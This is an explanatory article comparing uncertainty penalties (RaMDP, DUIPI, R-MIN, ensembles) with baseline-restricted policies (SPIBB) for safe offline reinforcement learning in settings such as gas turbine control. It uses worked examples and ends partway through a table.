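# Penalising uncertain action values or restricting the policy: which makes offline reinforcement learning safer

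## Learning from a fixed log, and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. A learner acts, observes what follows, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers say "batch"), the learner never acts and must produce a decision rule using only a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes. Process plants are an obvious application because, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, testing new settings there can be expensive, dangerous or impractical.

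For example, the product page for Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes a controller that keeps adjusting how a gas turbine distributes its fuel. Its developers trained it on recorded operating data to limit both nitrogen oxide emissions and combustion dynamics, the pressure oscillations that wear the machine, though reducing one tends to increase the other. Five turbines at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai use the controller. The main constraint on training was the amount of data. Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines* reports that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to produce as much data as reinforcement learning generally used at the time.

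An engineer in this position has a working controller, a log of what it did, and a learning algorithm that may recommend settings the old controller tried only twice. Two common safeguards are an uncertainty penalty and a policy restriction. The penalty lowers the estimated value of a decision, and lowers it more when there is less evidence. The restriction keeps the new decision rule close to the old one wherever data are scarce, however large the estimated gain from changing it. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on small test problems. Penalties tended to do better on average, while restrictions tended to do better in the worst 1% of runs. If this result holds up, the choice depends on whether the average or the worst 1% matters more, and therefore on exactly what those two figures measure.

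### States, actions and the estimated model

The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment. For a turbine, it might include the load, the outside temperature and the current valve settings. The action $a$ is what the controller does next. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each available action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and yields a numerical reward $r$, which for the turbine might fall as emissions and vibration rise. This setup is called a Markov decision process.

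Rewards arrive at every step, so the worth of a policy is a sum. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$G_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 0.36 of its face value. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The performance of a policy, $\rho(\pi)$, is its expected return from the starting state.

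The baseline policy $\pi_b$ is the existing policy that the new one must not fall below. Usually it also produced the log. The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of times the next state was then $s'$. Dividing one by the other gives the estimated transition probabilities,

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)},$$

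and averaging the recorded rewards for each pair gives $\hat R(s,a)$. Together they make up the estimated model.

The division discards the number of trials behind each estimate. The estimated model gives stable combustion a probability of 0.75 whether a valve setting produced it in three trials out of four or in 300 out of 400, but the second estimate is much more trustworthy. Penalties and restrictions both take the number of trials back into account. In problems too large for counting, neural networks estimate the action values, and something else has to replace $N$. A common substitute is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained on the same data, which serves as an estimate of uncertainty.

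### Two alternating steps

Given a model, policy iteration finds the best policy for it by repeating two steps. The evaluation step takes the current policy and computes its action values, which on the estimated model must satisfy

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')$$

for every pair of state and action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. With finitely many pairs this is a system of linear equations, and a computer can solve it directly. The improvement step then goes through the states and, in each one, gives all the probability to the action with the highest value. The result is a new policy, which needs evaluating in its turn, and so on until the policy stops changing.

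Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this works. Each improvement step yields a policy at least as good as the last one in every state, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop must end at an optimal policy. But that policy is optimal for whichever model was used in the equations. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the name Basic RL for optimising on the estimated model without allowing for uncertainty.

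Both safeguards modify this loop. In the taxonomy of Scholl and colleagues, penalties usually change the evaluation step and restrictions usually change the improvement step. When a change to evaluation lowers the value of one pair, the pairs that lead to it also lose value, through the sum in the equation above. A restriction leaves that equation unchanged and limits how the policy may use the resulting values.

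### Why optimising the estimates goes wrong

Suppose several actions have the same true value and each estimate carries some random error. The largest estimate is then probably one whose error happened to be positive. In symbols, for random scores $X_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a].$$

This is called the maximisation bias, or the optimizer's curse. Murphy illustrates it with a simple problem. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with reward 0. Going left also gives reward 0 but leads to a second state with many actions, each of which gives a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so going right is better. Suppose the second state has ten actions and the log contains one trial of each. The highest of the ten rewards is about +1.44 on average, which makes left look much better. With a hundred trials of each action, the highest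 of the ten average rewards is still expected to be about +0.05, which wrongly favours left. The expected maximum drops below zero only after roughly 240 trials per action.

A learner that can act corrects this error by going left, collecting low rewards and revising its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the error before deployment. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the overestimation of states and actions missing from the data as a persistent problem of offline methods for this reason.

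The errors are also uneven, because a baseline policy that rarely takes some actions leaves a log in which some state-action pairs occur only once or twice, even if the log as a whole is large. Laroche and colleagues found this on a five-by-five grid where the agent has to reach the opposite corner. A move goes in the requested direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to either side with probability 0.10 each. Suppose the log contains a single trial of an action that points away from the goal. With probability 0.05, that trial moved the agent towards the goal instead. The estimated model then has the action leading towards the goal with certainty, so it looks better than the sensible action, which does so 75% of the time. If twenty such pairs occur once each, at least one of these flukes appears in 64% of logs. A policy that maximises estimated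 value then chooses the misleading action, and moves away from the goal three times in four whenever it reaches that state. Laroche and colleagues call these false opportunities "chimaeras".

On this grid, the average performance of Basic RL did not rise steadily with the size of the log, which Laroche and colleagues attribute to fairly frequent catastrophic policies. Part of the reason is probably that a longer log includes state-action pairs that a shorter one missed. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) estimate a model in which a pair that never appears in the log has no successor states. Such a pair has no future reward, so Basic RL has little reason to choose it where rewards are never negative. This protection ends once the pair appears in the log.

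### A margin and a confidence level

The usual standard of safety for a policy learned in this way is a comparison with the baseline. Safe policy improvement asks for a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta ,$$

where both performances are those in the real environment and not in the estimated model. The margin $\zeta$ is the loss against the baseline that one is prepared to accept; *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls it the admissible performance loss. The confidence level is $1-\delta$. With $\zeta=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, a method may return a policy more than 2 points below the baseline for at most one log in twenty.

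Despite its name, the definition does not require the new policy to improve on the baseline, because $\zeta$ allows for a shortfall. A method that always returns the baseline satisfies it with $\zeta=0$ and $\delta=0$. The condition therefore only makes sense alongside a second aim, high performance. Laroche and colleagues combine the two by maximising performance on the estimated model while requiring the policy to fall at most $\zeta$ below the baseline in every model within a stated error of the estimated one. The error bound depends on the data and $\delta$, and is chosen so that, with high probability, the real environment is among those models.

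The probability in the formula can be taken over logs or over environments. In the theorem that Scholl and colleagues prove, the log is random, because running the baseline policy for another month would produce a different log and therefore a different learned policy. Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion that fixes the log and takes the probability over the environments that might have produced it. This second reading is closer to what someone with a single log needs to know. Experiments mostly test the first by repeatedly drawing new logs.

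This definition has two limits. It judges a policy only against the baseline, so the baseline itself has to be acceptable. And $\rho$ is an expectation over episodes, so a policy can pass and still have some terrible episodes, provided its average stays close enough to the baseline's.

### Hazards and cost limits are a separate matter

Scholl et al. and Laroche et al. both call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. It can mean that an agent explores a hazardous environment without damage, or that people can interrupt the agent. Safe policy improvement deals with a narrower danger, a bad policy that results from too little data.

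In the large related literature on safe offline reinforcement learning, "safe" has a different meaning. Galesloot and colleagues use a shield, which prevents the policy from choosing any action with too high a probability of reaching an unsafe state before a target state. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) assesses whole recorded trajectories by the cost they incurred, and analyses the effect of selecting the safe ones and imitating them. In its benchmarks, safe trajectories make up 9 to 52 percent of each pool.

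A turbine policy can meet one of these two notions of safety and fail the other. Suppose the old controller causes an emergency shutdown once a month. A new policy with the same shutdowns and slightly lower emissions is a safe policy improvement, but it violates any rule that forbids shutdowns. A policy that never shuts the machine down but runs it far below its usual efficiency could satisfy the rule and still perform worse than the baseline. A method can also aim for both kinds of safety. Galesloot and colleagues put a shield inside a safe policy improvement method and found that average and worst-case performance both rose, particularly with little data. The shield requires someone to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

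### Measuring the bad runs

One training run on one log cannot show whether a method is reliable, so researchers use test problems whose true environment they know. They draw a log, train a policy on it, compute the policy's true performance, and repeat with a new log. Laroche and colleagues did this 100,000 times and Scholl and colleagues 10,000 times. In the Random MDPs benchmark, which both groups use, every repetition also generates a new environment, so a bad run there may come from an unlucky log or from a hard problem. From these results, an engineer with a single log can learn how often the method fails on other logs, but not whether their own log is an unlucky one.

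To compare runs across environments, one rescales performance so that the baseline policy gets 0 and the optimal policy $\pi_*$ gets 1:

$$\bar\rho(\pi)=\frac{\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_b)}{\rho(\pi_*)-\rho(\pi_b)} .$$

On the five-by-five grid the baseline performs at 0.4 and the optimum at 0.6, so a policy at 0.5 has a normalised score of 0.5 and a policy at 0.2 has a score of −1. The score has no lower limit, and the same drop in performance lowers it more when the baseline is closer to the optimum. Laroche and colleagues construct some baselines that lie nine tenths of the way from a uniformly random policy to the optimal one. Against such a baseline, the random policy scores −9, and a policy 85% of the way to the optimum scores −0.5, which they call a good performance in that setting. The same score would be alarming with a weak baseline, so a negative score is hard to interpret without knowing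 how good the baseline was.

Papers on safe policy improvement usually report the mean of these scores and their 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, over more than 2,000 repetitions. Unlike the 1%-CVaR, a mistake rate does not measure how much worse the policy is. A method that scores −0.1 in 1% of runs has the same mistake rate as one that scores −9 in 1% of runs. The definition of safe policy improvement has a similar gap, since it does not limit how bad the policy may be in the remaining fraction $\delta$ of cases.

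Variance is a poor substitute for CVaR because it also counts returns above the mean. Suppose a method scores 0.2 in half of its runs and 0.8 in the other half. Its mean is 0.5, its variance 0.09 and its 1%-CVaR 0.2, so even its bad runs beat the baseline. A second method scores 0.53 in 99% of runs and −2 in the rest, when it wrecks the plant. Its mean is also about 0.5, but its 1%-CVaR is −2. Its variance is only about 0.063, so ranking by variance would favour it over the first method.

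The trouble with the 1%-CVaR is that it takes a great many runs. The chance that ten runs contain even one outcome from the worst 1% is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%,$$

so nine times in ten a comparison over ten runs has no observation from the tail at all. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of a single one, and a single one is hardly enough to average. In 10,000 runs the worst 1% consists of 100 runs, which is enough to work with.

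Training thousands of times is feasible on small test problems but usually too slow with neural networks. For a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, Laroche and colleagues used 300 runs and reported the mean of the worst 10%, or 30 runs. Common practice elsewhere gives less weight to the worst runs. Murphy, who warns that reinforcement learning experiments can have very high variance, repeats the recommendation to report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. This is sensible for judging typical performance, but it discards the bottom quarter of the runs, where any evidence about safety would be.

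### Four kinds of method

Brandfonbrener and colleagues classify offline methods by whether they change the evaluation step or the improvement step, and by whether they use an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

| | No explicit uncertainty estimate | Explicit uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation step changed | CQL | Pessimism |
| Improvement step changed | BCQ | Deep-SPIBB |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the plain uncertainty penalty "pessimism". CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the values of actions that are absent from the log and holds up the values of those that are present, without computing how uncertain each value is. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) lets the policy choose only actions that the baseline takes often enough relative to its most frequent action. Deep-SPIBB, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues propose, limits how far the policy can move from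 the baseline, with a tighter limit where uncertainty is high. It adapts SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), the main family of policy restrictions based on visit counts, to neural networks.

BCQ filters actions by how often the baseline chooses them in a given state, regardless of how often that state appears in the log. An action that the baseline takes half the time passes the filter even in a state that appears only twice, where the log may contain a single trial of it. An action that the baseline takes 1% of the time in a state with 100,000 visits can fail, even though the log contains about a thousand trials of it. A method based on visit counts would reject the first action and allow the second.

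Some methods don't fit neatly into one row. Murphy describes methods that subtract a multiple of the policy's distance from the baseline in both steps, so they are penalties in form but act much like restrictions. Still, a clean test of penalty against restriction would compare two methods from the same column of the table, ideally the right-hand one, and give both the same uncertainty estimate. CQL and deep-SPIBB differ in both row and column, so we couldn't tell from the result of a comparison alone which difference was responsible.

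## Penalising action values by their uncertainty

The simplest penalty changes only the rewards that go into policy iteration. RaMDP, short for reward-adjusted Markov decision process, replaces every average reward in the estimated model by

$$\tilde R(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

and otherwise works exactly like Basic RL. The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength. With $\kappa=1$, a pair that occurs once in the log loses 1 and a pair that occurs 100 times loses 0.1. The square root is there because the typical error of an average over $N$ independent trials shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times the data.

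Scholl and colleagues tested two other penalties alongside RaMDP. DUIPI estimates the uncertainty of each action value and subtracts a multiple of it from that value. R-MIN gives a state-action pair the worst possible value if the log contains too few trials of it, and otherwise uses the estimated value without a penalty.

### The problem behind RaMDP

RaMDP began as a shortcut. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from the set $\Xi$ of all transition probabilities that are compatible with the log. A candidate $P$ belongs to $\Xi$ if, for every pair, it differs from the estimated probabilities by at most an error $e(s,a)$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. They then look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

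$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\Xi}\;\big(\rho(\pi,P)-\rho(\pi_b,P)\big).$$

This is the robust baseline regret problem. Its solution is at least as good as the baseline whenever the real environment lies in $\Xi$, because the baseline is a candidate with a gain of zero.

In this formula both policies face the same $P$. Petrik and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which the baseline makes a slightly poor choice in a state with well-known transitions, then the best choice in a state with very uncertain ones. The optimal policy differs from the baseline only in the first state. Depending on how the uncertain transitions turn out, the optimal policy returns 11 or −9 and the baseline returns 10 or −10, so the gain is 1 either way. But anyone who compares the optimal policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, will reject this guaranteed improvement.

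The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time. Finding the worst $P$ for a single policy is easy, but finding the worst $P$ for the difference is hard because it has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline at once, and the two policies may pass through the same states. Petrik and colleagues prove NP-hardness by showing how to write any Boolean satisfiability problem in this form.

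One of their approximations separates the two policies again. It bounds the worst case of the new policy from below by lowering the rewards,

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. If the real environment lies in $\Xi$, no policy performs worse in reality than it does with these lowered rewards. The algorithm finds the best policy for the lowered rewards and compares it with the baseline's best case. Unless the new policy still comes out ahead, the algorithm returns the baseline.

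These deductions are very large. With 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, rewards of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the formula of Petrik and colleagues deducts about 4.2 from the reward of a state-action pair with 1,000 trials, even though that reward cannot exceed 1. They describe the results as extremely conservative. Laroche and colleagues replaced the large factor with the adjustable $\kappa$ and got their best results with $\kappa=0.003$. On a grid of that size, the original formula would correspond to a $\kappa$ above 100. The comparison with the baseline failed every time in their experiments, so they reported how the policies performed without it.

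The version of RaMDP now tested therefore keeps the $1/\sqrt N$ shape of the original but has neither its lower bound nor its fallback to the baseline. Dropping the fallback doesn't always hurt performance. In the example with returns of 11 and 10, both policies reach the same uncertain state and receive the same penalty, so the penalty cancels when the algorithm compares actions in the well-known state. Only the final comparison with the baseline's best case would have blocked the improvement.

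### How a penalty travels backwards

A deduction from one reward also lowers the value of every action that leads there. The evaluation equation is linear in the rewards, so for any policy $\pi$ the penalised value is the ordinary estimate minus the discounted deductions along the expected route:

$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)=\hat Q^\pi(s,a)-\kappa\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\frac{\gamma^{\,i}}{\sqrt{N(s_i,a_i)}}\Big].$$

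Suppose a route to a high reward consists of three actions with 100 trials each and a final action with a single trial. With $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the opening action loses

$$0.1+0.095+0.090+0.857\approx 1.14,$$

even though the log contains 100 trials of it. If the final action also had 100 trials, the loss would be 0.37. The algorithm can thus turn away from a doubtful route several steps before the doubtful part. A method that checked only the evidence for the next action would walk right up to it.

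The penalty lowers the values of earlier states only through actions that the policy would take. If an uncertain action has an alternative in the same state that is well covered by the data and has a higher penalised value, the improvement step picks the alternative, and the values of earlier states fall very little.

Because the deductions add up, a long route can lose more than a short one even if each of its actions has been tried many times. Fifty actions with 100 trials each lose 1.85 in total, more than the short route that ends in a single trial. The sum is right for a worst case in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction, and the error bounds of Petrik and colleagues add up along the route in the same way. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the sum exaggerates the danger of a long but familiar route.

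### DUIPI: carrying the variance along

Schneegass, Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compute the uncertainty of each action value instead of reading it off the visit count. They start from the variances of the estimated transition probabilities and rewards, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$, and update the variance of $Q$ alongside $Q$ itself. DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) is their fast version. Its update is

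$$\sigma_Q^2(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Big[\big(\gamma\hat P\big)^2\sigma_V^2(s')+\big(\hat R+\gamma V(s')\big)^2\sigma_P^2+\hat P^{\,2}\sigma_R^2\Big],$$

where $\hat P$, $\hat R$ and their variances belong to the transition from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the current policy, and $\sigma_V^2(s')$ is its variance. The terms cover doubt about what the next states are worth, about where the action leads and about the immediate reward. The $\sigma_V^2$ term carries uncertainty backwards.

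DUIPI begins with all values and variances at zero and a policy that chooses uniformly at random. In round $t$ it finds the action in each state with the highest penalised value

$$Q_u(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma_Q(s,a),$$

moves probability of up to $1/t$ to that action, and then recomputes $Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ for the changed policy. It repeats this until the numbers settle. The penalty affects only the choice of action, so $Q$ remains an ordinary estimate of what the policy will earn.

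If each deduction in the RaMDP example were a standard deviation and the errors were independent, adding variances would give the opening action an uncertainty of about 0.87 on the short route with the doubtful end and about 0.32 on the long familiar one. RaMDP ranks the two routes in the opposite order. DUIPI also accounts for how variable the outcomes were, which a visit count does not measure.

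The algorithm shifts probability gradually because moving to the best action at once can make it flip back and forth between two actions, and because the policy with the best penalised value often mixes actions. Splitting the choice evenly between two equally uncertain actions halves the variance of the value estimate if their errors are unrelated. In a two-state example from Schneegass and colleagues, the policy is deterministic without a penalty ($\xi=0$), but at $\xi=4$ it splits its choices almost evenly in both states.

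DUIPI relies on three approximations. First, it propagates errors only to first order, multiplying each input's error by the slope of the update and dropping the products of two errors, even though the update multiplies uncertain probabilities by uncertain values. This is reasonable when errors are small, but less so for a state-action pair tried only twice. Second, it treats the errors of different estimates as uncorrelated. Third, $Q_u$ is a lower bound with a stated confidence, such as 97.7% for $\xi=2$, only if the errors are normally distributed.

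Ignoring the correlations can keep uncertainty about later states from reaching earlier ones. If an action leads to four states with equal probability and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, DUIPI passes back only $\gamma\sigma/2$, because it assumes that the four errors partly cancel. They don't cancel if all four states lead to the same poorly known state. Schneegass and colleagues saw this problem on RiverSwim, a row of six states with a very large reward at the far end, where they used a negative $\xi$ to make the learner seek out uncertain states. DUIPI collected about 0.62 million in reward, compared with about 2.59 million for the version with all correlations, because the uncertainty about the far end did not properly reach the states before it. In a safety application, the same fault would penalise routes to uncertain states too little.

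DUIPI can also overestimate uncertainty. Suppose an action led to one state in nine trials out of ten and to another state in the tenth, and both states are worth 10 after discounting. The action is worth 10 whatever the exact probabilities are, but DUIPI calculates a standard deviation of about 1.4 because it ignores that the two probabilities must sum to one.

The reason to accept these drawbacks is that DUIPI is much faster. On RiverSwim, 5,000 updates took 14 seconds with DUIPI and seven minutes with the full calculation. Scholl and colleagues chose DUIPI because the correlations had made no difference on a maze with 18 states, and their own test problems were larger. But Schneegass and colleagues attribute the trouble on RiverSwim to the many state-action pairs that lead to the same next states. Large problems can have many such pairs too.

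### Actions that never appear in the log

When Scholl and colleagues first ran DUIPI, it sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the log. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, traces this to the way DUIPI estimates transition probabilities. It starts from a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a small number of imaginary trials spread evenly over all next states. If an action has no real trials, its estimated transition probabilities come entirely from the imaginary ones.

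In one of Scholl's benchmarks, which has 50 states and a prior weight of 0.1 for each, the model assigns an unseen action a 1/50 probability of leading to each state. The action's estimated value is therefore roughly the discounted average value of all states, including those next to the goal. If the states' values don't differ too much, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of a little over 40% of that estimate. At $\xi=0.5$, which Scholl used for the original version of DUIPI, the penalty reduces the estimate by only about a fifth. In a state far from the goal, where every familiar action is worth less than this reduced estimate, the unseen action still ranks highest.

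Scholl and colleagues therefore added a rule that if the log contains no trial of a state-action pair, the policy must give that action probability zero in that state wherever possible. They report a strong improvement and used only the amended version in their comparisons. With the rule in place, they chose $\xi = 0.1$ on this benchmark instead of 0.5, which suggests that much of the earlier penalty had served to discourage untried actions.

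This rule restricts the policy, because no estimated gain, however large, can override it. The DUIPI in the 2022 comparison is therefore a hybrid, and its results do not cleanly show what a penalty can do alone. RaMDP also needs a rule for pairs with $N=0$, where its formula divides by zero.

### R-MIN: the worst value for rare pairs

R-MIN turns an exploration method upside down. R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, gives rarely visited pairs the highest possible value so that a learner goes and tries them. A learner that cannot try anything needs the opposite, and R-MIN sets

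$$Q(s,a)=\frac{R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{if }N(s,a)\le N_\wedge ,$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward and $N_\wedge$ is a threshold. The fraction is the return from collecting the lowest reward forever. With $R_{\min}=-1$ and $\gamma=0.95$ it is −20. All other pairs keep their ordinary values from the evaluation equation. RaMDP has a counterpart in exploration as well, a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt N$ that rewards the learner for visiting rare pairs.

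Scholl and colleagues stress that R-MIN must reset the values of rare state-action pairs in every round of evaluation. If it reset them only at the end, the values of earlier actions would still include the optimistic estimates. Suppose a well-documented action leads with probability 0.05 to a state in which every action is rare. If R-MIN lowers the value of that state from 10 to −20 and the discount factor is 0.95, the value of the well-documented action falls by $0.95\times0.05\times30\approx1.4$.

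The threshold makes R-MIN crude. With $N_\wedge=3$, the setting Scholl and colleagues used, R-MIN treats a pair with three trials as worthless and a pair with four as no less reliable than one with 400. Below the threshold it behaves almost like a restriction, because the size of the estimated gain no longer matters. But it ignores what the baseline does. If the baseline regularly takes an action in a rarely visited state, R-MIN abandons that action when a better-documented one is available there.

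### One state and three actions

A constructed example shows how a penalty can be too weak or too strong. It has one state and one decision per episode, so no value propagates back from later states, and subtracting the penalty from the reward is the same as subtracting it from the value. The log contains 500 decisions by the baseline.

| Action | Baseline probability | Visit count | Estimated value | True value |
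|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.80 | 400 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Occasional | 0.19 | 95 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

The baseline is worth $0.80\times10.0+0.19\times10.6+0.01\times6.0=10.074$. The best policy always takes the occasional action and earns 10.6. Basic RL would choose the rare action, because five lucky trials raised its estimated value to more than twice its true value.

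Now subtract $c/\sqrt N$ from each estimate and take the action with the highest result.

| Strength | Usual | Occasional | Rare | Choice | True value of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=5$ | 9.75 | 9.99 | 10.76 | Rare | 6.0 |
| $c=8$ | 9.60 | 9.68 | 9.42 | Occasional | 10.6 |
| $c=12$ | 9.40 | 9.27 | 7.63 | Usual | 10.0 |

At $c=5$ the penalty is too small to cancel the lucky estimate, and the new policy is far worse than the baseline. At $c=8$ the penalty cancels the lucky estimate, and the new policy chooses the occasional action, which is the best one. At $c=12$ the penalty also rules out the occasional action, although 95 trials support it. The resulting policy is worth 10.0, slightly less than the baseline, because the baseline takes the occasional action 19% of the time.

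As the penalty grows, the policy moves towards the action with the most data, which may perform differently from the baseline. Here, the results are the same only if the baseline always takes the usual action. A very strong penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will do at least as well as the baseline.

The occasional action wins when $c$ lies between about 7.3 and 9.5. The width of this range depends on the numbers chosen. If the estimate for the rare action were 11.5 instead of 13.0, the range would run from about 2.9 to 9.5. If the estimate for the occasional action were 10.3 instead of 10.5, there would be no such range, and the choice would jump straight from the rare action to the usual one. With the original numbers, R-MIN is easier to tune, since any threshold from 5 to 94 trials selects the occasional action, but at $N_\wedge=3$ it wrongly selects the rare action.

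Schneegass and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on a simulated archery task. With 100 observations, a mild penalty of $\xi=0.5$ raised the average reward from 0.14 to 0.16, while $\xi=2$ cut it to 0.05.

### Disagreement in place of counts

Visit counts stop being useful when states consist of continuous measurements, because the exact same turbine reading hardly ever occurs twice. A single neural network's estimate comes with no indication of how much data lies behind it either, so the penalty uses the disagreement among an ensemble. The $K$ networks have different random starting weights or different resamples of the log, and the variance of their outputs $f_k$ around the mean $\bar f$ is

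$$\sigma_{\rm ens}^2(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

All the networks have to fit the same observations, so their values are similar where the log has plenty of data but can differ more where data are scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this spread as an approximation to the uncertainty from a full Bayesian calculation. In the general form in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner maximises the average estimated value minus a constant times the uncertainty.

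Suppose five networks estimate the value of one action as 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and of another as 4, 8, 13, 16 and 19. The averages are 10 and 12, so without a penalty the second action looks better. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 5.4. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 9.86 and 6.6, so the first action now looks better.

*UNIQ* (2026) describes neural counterparts of all three tabular methods. MOPO trains an ensemble of models of the environment and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the reward, much as RaMDP subtracts a penalty based on counts. Because MOPO changes the reward, its penalty also carries back to earlier steps along the route, as RaMDP's does. UNIQ subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average value, as DUIPI does. Another method gives a penalty of minus infinity for entering a region where the models disagree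 too much, which is the most extreme form of R-MIN.

SAC-N takes the lowest value that any of its networks gives, which has much the same effect as an explicit penalty (*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the networks' estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of two lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54 and the lowest of a hundred about 2.5. Adding networks therefore strengthens the penalty but requires more computation, and SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to work reliably. A successor, EDAC, adds a training term that keeps the networks different from one another, because networks that give the same value produce no penalty even where they are all wrong.

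Ensemble disagreement is weaker evidence than a visit count, because a count of zero is a fact about the log, whereas disagreement also depends on the networks and how they were trained. The ideal penalty would be the model's true error, but as *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, nobody can calculate that without access to the real environment, so every method uses a stand-in. Some stand-ins don't separate a lack of data from randomness in the outcomes, so they penalise an action with noisy outcomes however much data there is about it. The scale of the disagreement also changes from task to task, so a penalty constant that suits one turbine may be far too weak or too strong for the next. UNIQ tries to correct for this by rescaling the disagreement before applying the penalty.

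## Restricting the policy to stay near a baseline

Policy restrictions differ in how much data they treat as sufficient, and in how far they let the policy depart from the baseline when data are scarce.

### Πb-SPIBB: copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues use a fixed visit count $N_\wedge$ as the line. The bootstrapped set contains every state-action pair that appears in the log at most that often:

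$$\mathcal B=\{(s,a): N(s,a)\le N_\wedge\}.$$

("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline.) In their main algorithm, Πb-SPIBB, the new policy must give every action in this set exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. The improvement step does the following in each state $s$:

1. Copy $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ for every action in the bootstrapped set.
2. Add up the baseline's probabilities for all the other actions.
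3. Give this sum to whichever of those other actions has the highest estimated value $Q(s,a)$, and give the rest of them probability zero.

If all the actions are in the bootstrapped set, the first step assigns all the probability and the policy copies the baseline in that state. Policy iteration starts from the baseline and uses this improvement step in place of the usual one. Laroche and colleagues prove that it ends at the policy with the highest estimated performance among those that obey the rule. They also prove a safe policy improvement theorem for this policy. The method needs negligibly more computation than Basic RL.

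State-action pairs that never appear in the log have a count of zero, so they belong to the bootstrapped set without a special rule. If the baseline never takes an action in some state, the new policy never takes it there either. Scholl and colleagues had to add this restriction to DUIPI as a separate rule. However, the algorithm needs the baseline's probabilities as an input. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) deals with the case where they are unknown and the learner has to estimate them from the log.

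Πb-SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have been tried more than $N_\wedge$ times. If only one has, the only probability available to reassign is that action's own baseline probability, which goes back to the same action. With $N_\wedge=10$, a state therefore needs at least 22 visits, and usually many more. If the baseline takes one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the second action reaches 11 trials only after about 1,100 visits.

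### The three actions again

In the earlier example with one state, the usual action has 400 trials, the occasional one 95 and the rare one 5. Their estimated values are 10.0, 10.5 and 13.0, but the rare action is really worth only 6.0. Πb-SPIBB gives these policies:

| Setting | Usual | Occasional | Rare | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 10.074 |
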